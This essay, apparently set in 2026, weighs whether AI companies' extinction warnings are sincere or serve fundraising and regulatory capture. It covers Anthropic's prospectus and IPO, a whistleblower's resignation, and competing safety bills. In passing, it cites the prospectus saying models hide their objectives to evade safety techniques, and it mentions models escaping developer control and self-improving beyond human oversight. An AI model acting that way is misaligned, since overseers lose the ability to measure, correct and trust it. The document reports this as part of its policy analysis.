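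Axios accepts neither reading and points out that leading figures in AI have given similar odds for years. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent, and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". On this account, the people at Anthropic were repeating what they normally say, but to a far larger audience than usual. That seems the most likely explanation of Hubinger's post, though it doesn't settle why the company lets its staff talk this way. Some executives may well have noticed that such talk doesn't harm the company.

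Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If he is right, the companies' public statements are milder than their private ones, whereas a company exaggerating the danger to impress investors would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is the testimony of one former employee, but he was in a position to know.

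US securities law also makes a planned stunt less likely. A company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about publicity that could look like an attempt to attract buyers. Anthropic's June 1 announcement gives little beyond the fact of the filing and states that it is not an offer to sell securities. Lawyers who were that careful in June would probably have objected to a staged resignation in September.

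Anthropic had faced similar accusations earlier in the year. Newport aimed his charge of doom trolling at "When AI builds itself", a company report that described AI agents improving themselves beyond human control. Critics also called Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the model Claude Mythos Preview fear marketing. Outsiders could check some of the danger in that case. That month Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. The model's hacking skills were therefore real, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by publicising them, but nobody can run a similar test of a 10 percent chance of extinction.

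### What the prospectus and the share price can show

The resignation left Anthropic's lawyers with the awkward job of explaining the risk of extinction to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how they would word it. An article on The State of AI argued that extinction had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, because discussing it set the company apart as the careful one and did it no harm. Now its officers and directors would have to sign a legal document describing the risks.

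Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages deal with risk. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It tells investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

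In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a prospectus. The prospectus has a risk section of about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. The length proves little, since much of the section covers ordinary business matters, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. The passage on competition is more revealing, because Anthropic says there that its success depends on having the best models and concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

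A signed prospectus is only slightly better evidence of sincerity than a post on X. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk, but have much weaker grounds for complaint if it listed a risk that never materialised, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. After Hubinger's post, leaving out extinction would have been hard to defend even if every director thought the idea was silly.

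Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, the most any company had raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, although the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about the outlook for AI.

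So a company can tell investors that its product might end humanity and still raise a record sum from them, which is some evidence that extinction warnings don't frighten investors away. It doesn't show that the warnings attracted any, because buyers had more ordinary reasons to invest. As Stan notes, Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Investors were also buying very large share offerings before Coxon resigned. SpaceX had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion.

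Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study, which compares the change in its share price that day with the change they would have expected from the prices of similar companies. In September 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies Coxon accused, was publicly traded, so nobody could run an event study on them. Private funding rounds are a poor substitute because the parties negotiate them over weeks or months, which makes the effect of a single warning hard to isolate. The claim that warnings raise money therefore rests on plausibility and on the order of events. Researchers will be able to test it better from now on, at least for Anthropic.

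### Which companies warn

Executives' public statements offer indirect evidence about the motive. If they warned of extinction because it made money, anyone whose company depends on enthusiasm for AI would have a reason to give the same warning, but many of them dismiss the risk.

Jensen Huang is the clearest example of an executive who gained from the excitement about AI but dismissed fears of it, and perhaps nobody gained more. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Yet when a New Yorker writer told him in 2023 that human obsolescence seemed near, Huang replied that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. That June, Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up,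 or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. When asked about extinction on television, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation and avoided the question.

The warnings have come mainly from the heads of companies that specialise in advanced AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement of 2023. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, so some defenders of the companies are wrong to count it among the firms that keep quiet. By September 2026 the specialists sounded more worried. Marcus notes that OpenAI's chief scientist made a statement similar to Hubinger's. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more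 robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

The list of those who warn of extinction fits the founders' beliefs before they had companies at least as well as it fits their companies' needs. A skeptic can attribute the pattern to funding. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for AI out of large existing businesses, which a reputation for endangering humanity could hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to fund years of losses, so they have more use for a story about unlimited power. But DeepMind belongs to Google, which has as much to protect as Microsoft does, and Hassabis still signed. Mistral, a French developer that also relies on outside investors, has not made extinction part of its message.

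### Whether the warnings follow the fundraising

If executives used fear to attract investors, we would also expect their warnings to cluster around funding rounds. Altman's record doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes him as saying at a conference in 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That November, with ChatGPT a worldwide success, he told an interviewer that he didn't think people would go extinct and that he expected "the best world ever". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction.

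Amodei also sounded more optimistic as his company grew. In October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on how good life could be if AI goes well. He wrote it partly because he had a reputation as a doomer. If he had thought that doom attracted investors, he would have had reason to keep emphasizing it while he was raising money.

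The same record fits a more cynical account of Altman. He might have talked about extinction when OpenAI was small and needed attention, then dropped the subject once it had customers and politicians to reassure. He does seem to have adjusted his message to his audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023 he listed dangers such as disinformation and economic disruption, but not the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015. He did tell senators that the technology could go "quite wrong", and later that month he signed the extinction statement. His growing optimism may also have been sincere. The dates can't show which account is right, but under neither was extinction his regular pitch to investors.

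Anthropic's share sale fits the critics' argument better. But preparations lasted from June to November, so a warning at almost any time in the second half of 2026 would have come before the sale and looked suspicious. These companies raise money so often that a warning would look convenient in most months.

### What it costs to warn

Several people who warn about AI have sent a costly signal, an act that would demand too much of someone who did not believe what they were saying. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was ready to give up shares worth millions of dollars so that he could criticise the company, although OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but his sacrifice was smaller because he was 75 and already famous.

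Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic shortly before it went public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had worked there for four months and needed to stay for six before he owned any shares. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would benefit if his warning raised the value of AI companies in general. But he accused OpenAI as well, and if he had wanted to make money from AI shares, he would have done better to stay two more months and keep his Anthropic shares too. According to Marcus, people have also spread falsehoods about how long he worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

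These sacrifices are strong evidence that Coxon and Kokotajlo meant what they said. They are weaker evidence that the companies are sincere, because the executives who stayed have become very rich. Newport argues that if the leaders of these companies really think their products may destroy the economy or the species, they should stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others, and that if they don't think so, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a small number of shareholders.

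The founders of AI companies have long argued that if they stopped, a less careful company would take their place. Someone who accepts this can sincerely believe in the danger and keep building. But anyone who wanted to keep a well-paid and interesting job would also like to believe it, so the argument is a poor defence of their judgement even if it explains how they could be sincere.

One of Newport's readers replied by pointing to fossil-fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to hide it, as one would expect when a danger threatens sales. Critics could answer that AI companies probably see less commercial harm in talking about danger than oil companies did. But it is still unusual for a company to publicise the dangers of its own products, and the marketing theory has to explain why AI companies do. A company with frightened founders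 and outspoken staff might do so without any plan.

AI companies spend money on safety research and sometimes delay or withhold products, which defenders offer as another costly signal. Merchant would count this as part of the advertising. He argues that OpenAI spent years showing off the power of its models while keeping them away from bad actors, and that this restraint led journalists and academics to trust the company and believe its later alarming announcements. Caution that earns a company trust may recover its cost, so it is weak evidence of whether the company is afraid.

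### People with nothing to sell

Many people who give the same warnings don't work for AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were warning about smarter-than-human machines years before the present companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei, before he joined it, not to keep making AI systems larger. They also list others who have raised concerns, including academics, members of Congress, the late Pope, and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked in 2023 for the chance that AI would kill everyone, Khan said she had to stay an optimist and offered "maybe, like, 15 percent". She ran an agency that polices large companies and had no reason to promote their shares.

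Weiss-Blatt doubts that such outsiders are as disinterested as they look. She writes in Techdirt that Altman at least has a product, while some people sell the panic itself and get a career and an income from it. Marcus estimates that doomers have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. A campaigner who lives on donations has a reason not to announce that the danger has passed. Skeptics have a financial interest too, since they sell books and newsletters. But an interest in alarming donors is quite different from an interest in keeping Anthropic's share price high. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, which would destroy much of what their investors are paying for.

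It is therefore hard to argue that people warn of extinction only because the industry profits, since outsiders warn of it too. Their warnings are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Khan, for example, was not an AI researcher and may have based her 15 percent on other people's estimates.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the dispute about motives is irrelevant. If executives can raise money by talking about danger, that may be a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't affect how a superintelligent machine would behave. They are right about that, but most people who hear that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent can't assess the argument themselves. They have to decide how far to trust Hubinger, who gave the figure as a personal estimate, so both his sincerity and his skill at predicting such things matter. He is very probably sincere, but nobody yet knows how good his predictions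 are.

### The price of public alarm

Merchant assumed in 2023 that a company selling fearsome power did not need to worry about scaring people off. But by 2026 many Americans were hostile to AI. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI but, in the same article, calls it a deeply unpopular technology.

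It is hard to know how much of this hostility the warnings caused. Axios points out that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before most of them had heard anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. But the warnings are unlikely to have helped. Axios compares them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Researchers may use 10 percent as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but ordinary listeners take it as a reason to stop development. Capital Brief describes founders as baffled when the public believes what they say.

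Executives who warn of extinction to make money would have to weigh this anger against any investment the warnings attract. In September 2026 the anger was already reaching politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic far more than a few cancelled subscriptions would. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters.

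Shareholders respond faster than the public, though. Anthropic had its $81.3 billion by the end of November, and the Congress that might restrict it does not take office until January 2027. A company that needed money soon could reasonably have decided to deal with the public's anger later. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic reasoned this way, and an executive who sincerely feared extinction would have had the same incentive to raise the money first.

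## Whether warnings win companies the rules they want

Critics suspect that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investment and win the rules they want from legislators. They call the latter regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this idea in 1971, writing that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. One of his examples was trucking, where federal licensing kept new carriers out.

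### From alarm to rules

Suppose a frightened Congress required every AI developer to hold a licence and pay for safety tests, at a cost of $20 million a year each. Compliance would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion a year, and 50% at a start-up that brings in $40 million.

How much this matters depends on who has to comply. In June 2026 two members of the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft law whose binding duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The start-up would pay nothing. Other proposals set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers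 smaller companies over time. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now will cost $5 million in six years.

Alarm can also give companies influence as experts. If AI is extremely dangerous and only a few companies understand it, legislators will naturally ask those companies what the law should be. When Sam Altman proposed a federal AI regulator at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman said he loved his current job. Even an honest expert from the industry can be a problem, because people tend to recommend the precautions they already take. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

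Accelerationists also argue from urgency, and companies can profit from that argument too. If China is about to overtake the United States, safety rules look like a handicap and public support for AI looks like national defence. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals that cited Chinese competition as a reason to shield AI companies from state laws, let them train on copyrighted work and help them build infrastructure. A year later the Trump administration asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI safety and discrimination rules. The tech industry and venture capitalists praised the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

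Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, used the same argument in September 2026. In *AIPolitics 29*, Saunders (2026) describes how Johnson, speaking on television, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and left safety to the companies' sense of responsibility. The AI bill due for a House vote that week dealt with who pays for electrical substations.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants government to slow AI down, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. He may be right about the danger, but the restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

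### Altman's licence and California's bill

At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that the new agency should license the development of the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. He also said that new rules should not stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating. But Time reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Congress never created the agency. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

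Altman's later opposition to licensing doesn't fit the idea that he wanted it to keep competitors out. Once the White House was offering no rules at all, he may have decided that would be cheaper still. Or he may simply have told each committee roughly what it wanted to hear. Either way, the warnings of 2023 did not win OpenAI a protective licence.

In 2024, a California bill tested the companies' support for regulation. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

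Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for changes that would limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that they don't want regulatory capture, though their defenders cite it as proof. A company that wants rules its small competitors can't afford has no use for a bill that exempts them, so even a cynical Google would have opposed this one. The opposition does refute the simpler idea that companies warn of danger because they welcome regulation. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement a year earlier, and their companies still fought a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

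The laws California did pass were milder. Anthropic backed SB 53, signed in 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that two more AI bills Newsom signed in 2026 also lacked the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a federal version of that requirement after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

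### The bill Anthropic circulated

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was publicly asking for strong federal rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He called for mandatory tests for dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that the company also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law.

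On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model. The danger would have had to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court.

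Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both would have outside evaluators check companies' models. Anthropic's draft set no standards for these evaluators and let them certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

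Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But safety advocates had reservations about the House proposal too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because it overrode too many state laws.

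*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to become law. He said the damage thresholds came from existing California law. He also said that a power to halt models needed some protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

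Cimino's account is a good example of influence through expertise. Legislators asked a company they were thinking of regulating to write the regulation, and its draft protected the company. Anthropic had some reason to fear the government. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says officials already block models first and argue later, citing Anthropic's Fable 5. He agrees that officials could abuse the power to block models but still thinks Anthropic put its business first.

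David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the same draft as too broad. He objected that it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier system, and so would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If he and the safety advocates are both right, the bill would burden small developers without giving the government much power to stop large ones, which is close to what Stigler's theory predicts.

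The draft bill comes closest to capture of all the cases here, though it wasn't entirely self-serving. Hashim credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. The bill failed because safety advocates attacked it within days and Anthropic began to retreat.

### Amodei's November plan

About six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles:

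- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like that of employees
- a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next
- government could control the pace of frontier development, including by blocking training or releases

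Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with that minimum should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both points answer complaints about the October draft.

Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him making the argument that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses running many small custom models can't. He again criticised the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, about a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*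 (2026).

Sacks is right that such a threshold could hurt smaller developers. But Congress could raise it without changing the rest of the plan, and Sacks said in October that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Safety advocates would resist raising it too far, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. Courts would make companies pay for the harm they cause, and companies wouldn't need official approval in advance. This would favour start-ups, which may have little to lose in a lawsuit. It also works badly for the disasters that Amodei fears, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei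 wants to keep liability and add regulation.

The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who has to wait. Suppose the company is four months ahead of a competitor. If only Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using its newest model to build the next, it would lose about three-quarters of its lead. If the competitor also had to wait on reaching the same level, Anthropic would keep its lead. A company that wanted to protect its position would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so would a company that wanted safety, because otherwise a competitor could reach the dangerous level without waiting. Anthropic's support for a universal rule is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

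Anthropic's voluntary steps are slightly more informative. Amodei said that the company had recently postponed releases of frontier models and delayed the start of training on its next one by six weeks. Such delays put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, though probably a small one. EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expected Amodei's proposals to have no material effect on Anthropic's revenue in the near term.

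In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded the November plan, Amodei (2026) says that his company has argued for regulation even when this "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies just want to strengthen their position and keep out new competitors.

If the companies were using fear to obtain favourable federal rules, it had not worked by December 2026. VandeHei and Allen count eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second calls for a slowdown, with no new laws and no real enforcement. During those weeks the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that officials in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders and coming to see them as a political liability. A skeptic could reply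 that the companies wanted a voluntary accord because it makes them look responsible without binding them. That would suit a company that only pretended to want regulation, but not one that hoped to use regulation against start-ups, because the accord doesn't bind start-ups either.

### Restraint among competitors

Employees called for a slower pace before their bosses did. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems themselves.

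These employees seem to have little to gain from new barriers to start-ups. Those with shares in their employers could lose some of that wealth if development slowed, although signing is an easy way to express a view. An international agreement could preserve the leading companies' current ranking, which might suit the ones in front, but it would restrain all of them.

The letter also suggests that the executives have a motive that has little to do with Congress, which is to keep their researchers. In his November essay, Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, restraint can help Anthropic hire better people, and its competitors have a reason to copy its restraint.

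Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, six weeks after the letter, Amodei's essay prompted the four biggest AI laboratories to endorse a slower pace within nine hours. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

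The subscribers and Sacks both think that large AI companies gain from restraint, but they disagree about who loses. Sacks says start-ups lose because they can't afford the rules. The subscribers think customers lose when companies stop competing to improve their products. This can happen. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and sought protection from antitrust law so they could stop together. Much of their advertising had only moved smokers from one brand to another, so a joint halt could save them all money. AI companies spend far more than that on computing to keep up with one another, and a joint slowdown might save some of it.

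On the other hand, Anthropic's and OpenAI's high valuations depend largely on investors expecting rapid improvement, so a slowdown could cost the companies more than it saved. The subscribers also face a legal difficulty, because US courts don't usually infer an illegal agreement merely from competitors behaving alike. Companies are also free to lobby together for rules that hurt their competitors, as the Supreme Court established in 1961 in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Antitrust law therefore offers little protection against regulatory capture when companies achieve it by lobbying.

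The lawsuit shows why the companies might want government to impose a slowdown, though an allegation alone does not show that they conspired. If they arrange a slowdown among themselves, their customers may sue, and if one company slows down alone, the others may overtake it.

### Rival money in the 2026 elections

Critics sometimes write as if people who warn about AI and people who want to speed it up were part of the same industry. The campaign for the November 2026 elections is a test of that view, because both groups spent money on it.

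Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

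Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. After the election the newsletter Transformer, which Hashim edits, judged in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" that the industry's campaign groups, which had the bigger early fund, had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. It also concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the safety groups may have done well partly by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

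The rich donors on each side spent millions to defeat the other's candidates, so they were not pursuing a single interest in any ordinary sense. They disagreed about whether states should restrain AI companies, probably the question that matters most to those companies. Their interests did overlap in places, since Leading the Future wanted one national standard in place of differing state laws, and Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of those laws. A campaigner against biased hiring software might also notice that the largest sums on both sides came from people who think AI is about to change the world.

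The same division appeared within OpenAI. Brockman helped fund the campaign against strict state rules. On November 30, after the election, he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and for laboratories to prove their safeguards before going further. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may want only federal limits. The memo alone is an incomplete guide to the policies OpenAI's leaders have supported.

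### When a rule helps a company and the public

A rule can favour a large company and still reduce risk. Drug trials are expensive, which gives big pharmaceutical companies an advantage over small ones, but few patients would want regulators to abolish the trials for that reason. If untested AI models could help someone build a bioweapon, a law that required tests might save many lives and also enrich Anthropic.

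In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people who stand to profit can support the same law. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay and called the chief executives who ask for regulation the bootleggers. The comparison helps explain why a law might pass, but a law can be good or bad regardless of who profits from it. Andreessen also has an interest, because his firm invests in start-ups that would have to obey the rules.

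An honest company and a cynical one may ask for the same law, so their responses to changes in it are more informative. If legislators exempted small developers, a company that wanted to keep competitors out would lose interest, while one that feared its own models would have no reason to object. If legislators gave the government more power over the largest companies, the cynical company would oppose the change. An honest company might still argue over the details, as Cimino did about abuse of the power to halt models, but it would have to propose a measure that could stop a dangerous model. Private drafts are better evidence than speeches, because a company that asks for strong rules in public and weak ones in private probably wants the weak ones.

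It also matters whether people with no stake in the companies support a rule. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list whether companies benefit from talk of existential risk among the questions that divide people who work on AI's harms. But they find that researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about extinction support many of the same policies, and that both usually doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. A rule that both groups want is unlikely to serve only Anthropic's interests.

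By these standards OpenAI's record looks poor, since Altman asked for licences and then argued against them, and the company opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's record is mixed. It helped to weaken SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm support, and its October draft was much milder than its public position. Its November plan is strong but so far exists only as an essay.

On December 7 Amodei defended this history in a reply to a critic on X, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said Anthropic had been pragmatic and sought the toughest rules politically possible. He conceded that the October text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its provisions on state laws were too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support the five measures in his plan, and said this would soon be clear. The new Congress meets in January 2027. If it writes those measures into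 a bill and raises the threshold so that only frontier companies have to comply, and Anthropic still lobbies for the bill, Sacks's charge will be much harder to sustain.

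## Whether warnings draw attention away from present harms

Extinction warnings could help AI companies, even without winning them favourable laws, by drawing attention away from harm that AI already does. Emily Bender made this accusation in 2023, and it is still one of the most common complaints about the warnings. That June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, names fraud, AI-made images of child abuse, copyright infringement and political deepfakes as the dangers that need urgent legislation. Other critics would add discrimination, exploited labour and police surveillance.

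The claim is that people devote attention, money or legislative effort to extinction that they would otherwise have devoted to present harms. This requires the total to be fixed, or to grow too little to make up the loss. Suppose a legislature holds ten hours of hearings on AI in a year, eight of them on present harms. Warnings of extinction then alarm its members into holding thirty hours, twelve of them on present harms. The share of time spent on present harms falls from 80 to 40 percent, but the number of hours rises by half.

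### Where the budget is fixed

Some resources are fixed, at least for a while. A researcher who spends Monday on runaway superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software, and a regulator with twenty inspectors has to decide where to send them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report that critics worry about such "intellectual, regulatory and material resources". Their examples of the idea's influence include the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to chair a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a post that only one person can hold at a time.

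*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that public concern about one danger generally increases concern about others. For example, someone who stops trusting AI companies because they fear extinction may well become more willing to believe that those companies' chatbots harm children.

Even where airtime is limited, the warnings may displace coverage unrelated to AI. In mid-September 2026, extinction was the top story on the American evening news, according to a post on the conservative media-watchdog site NewsBusters, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). A half-hour programme that opens with extinction has to drop another story, but that story could just as easily be about the weather as about data centres.

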